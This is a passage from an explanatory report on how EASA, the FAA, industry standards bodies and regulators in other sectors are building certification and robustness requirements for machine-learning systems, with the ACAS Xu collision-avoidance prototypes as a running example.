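None of EASA's objectives is yet a general legal requirement. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) adds that it includes both supervised learning, which uses training examples labelled with correct answers, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples.

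Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will then connect the general framework to the rules for aircraft, air traffic management and other areas, so the first would not by itself show a manufacturer how to certify an aircraft.

The guidance is changing faster than the law. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 and extends the guidance to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning removes people further from the decision logic, because they specify the reward and the training environment instead of giving examples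 of correct decisions.

According to the blog summary, the draft would also allow a system that makes operations safer overall to qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its failures would otherwise require, except where those failures would be the most catastrophic. The ACAS Xu prototypes show why this needs care. They did slightly better than the table in simulation, the kind of benefit the proposal would reward, but they also steered aircraft into the collisions that Bak and Tran found. An average improvement does not reveal such encounters, and a lower assurance level would reduce the effort developers put into looking for them.

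Industry is writing a standard that regulators could accept as a way to comply, much as they accept DO-178C for software. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. It had not been published by early December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible committee's web page, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026 as the target. The committee expects to publish the accompanying worked examples in mid-2027.

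The first edition covers only supervised learning that ends before the network enters service, and developers may not use it if the safety assessment calls for a level above C. Like EASA's guidance, it follows the W-shaped process. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) tries out a W-shaped process on a collision-avoidance system compressed with networks, as research, not as an application for approval.

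### The American approach

The FAA's machine learning web page, *Technical Discipline*, likewise states that assuring the safety of machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". EASA writes general guidance first, whereas the FAA works through individual projects and records each agreed solution in an issue paper. The FAA's 2024 roadmap keeps existing processes wherever they are adequate, starts with functions of low criticality, and initially excludes networks that keep learning in service. It places responsibility on designers and developers, not on the AI.

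The two authorities also differ in what they want to examine. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts more weight on the development process than on the finished network. In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics for which developers should set requirements and supply evidence:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
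- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity, the change in output when the input changes slightly
- completeness of the data

The request about sensitivity is the most direct one either authority has made for evidence of how a network behaves on similar inputs. A developer could answer it with a proven bound on the Lipschitz constant. For ACAS Xu, the bound would have to apply to the scores, and the developer would also have to show what happens where two scores are close. As with EASA's LM-12, the developer proposes the acceptable value.

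The FAA's use of "behaviour" is less helpful because it counts outputs as unintended only when the input is outside the domain. A small region of wrong advisories in the middle of the domain would then be intended behaviour with an error in it. The requirements on error and sensitivity would have to catch it, and a measure of average error could easily miss it.

The FAA's emphasis on the finished product makes sense for a small control network, because engineers can examine it almost completely. Nobody can do this for a network that processes camera images, so the argument for its safety has to rely more on the quality of the data and the training process.

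The FAA is still looking for a general method. Paul, Prince and colleagues wrote a report for the agency on "Overarching Properties", an approach in which developers argue from stated premises that a system is safe. Their example was an AI system that aligns aircraft with a runway. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, going further than the FAA, which prefers existing ones. Manufacturers want the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, to agree on a single approach. Ryan's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the two authorities agreed that their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

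### The highest level with a worked case

The highest assurance level with a clearly documented case is D, for the Collins cruising-altitude network. Collins first sent the FAA a paper on the network's design and operating domain, its training data and process, and its test results. According to Ford, Collins and the FAA then worked together for more than a year. The FAA recorded the agreed method in an approved issue paper and did not relax any level D requirement to accommodate the network. Ford said the aim was to test the certification path, not to provide a new capability.

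Companies have aimed for higher certification levels. Daedalean, which develops camera systems for aircraft, planned to certify traffic detection at level C in 2023 and to reach level B in 2024 for an emergency landing system that controls the aircraft directly. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first European approvals to be for systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. There seems to be no public confirmation of any approval at level C or above.

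A collision-avoidance network would probably need level A or B. EASA has said it will not initially accept learned components at those levels, and the experts drafting ED-324 have not agreed on any guidance for them. Under present policy, then, a network like the ACAS Xu prototypes has no route to approval as the sole decision logic under either framework.

### Road vehicles, spacecraft and machinery

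ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the main standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise without any component failing. Under it, developers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances such as low sun or an unusual road user that lead a working system to behave dangerously. They classify scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to shrink the hazardous groups. Such a search should find cases like the one in Tempe, where a person crossed away from a crosswalk. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds AI-specific guidance and includes robustness among the properties a developer may need to demonstrate. Both give developers reasons to study similar inputs, but neither sets a limit on how much an output may change between them. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

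The guidance for European space projects is explicitly optional. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the body that writes standards for these projects, covers all software except the most critical category. It describes tests with added noise, adversarial tests and proofs of robustness to input variation, and lets each project decide which to use. Some of its advice looks weak compared with the research. It presents neuron coverage as a proxy for a test set's effectiveness, although high coverage is far too easy to achieve. It also warns that proof becomes difficult even for shallow networks, but current verifiers can prove or disprove many properties of the six-layer ACAS Xu prototypes within minutes.

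The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness and, where appropriate, to take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Ståhl and Romani explain that in May 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, stopped these rules from applying directly to machinery and its AI safety components. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the separate regulation on machinery. Until then, the maker of a forklift with AI braking can follow the standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.
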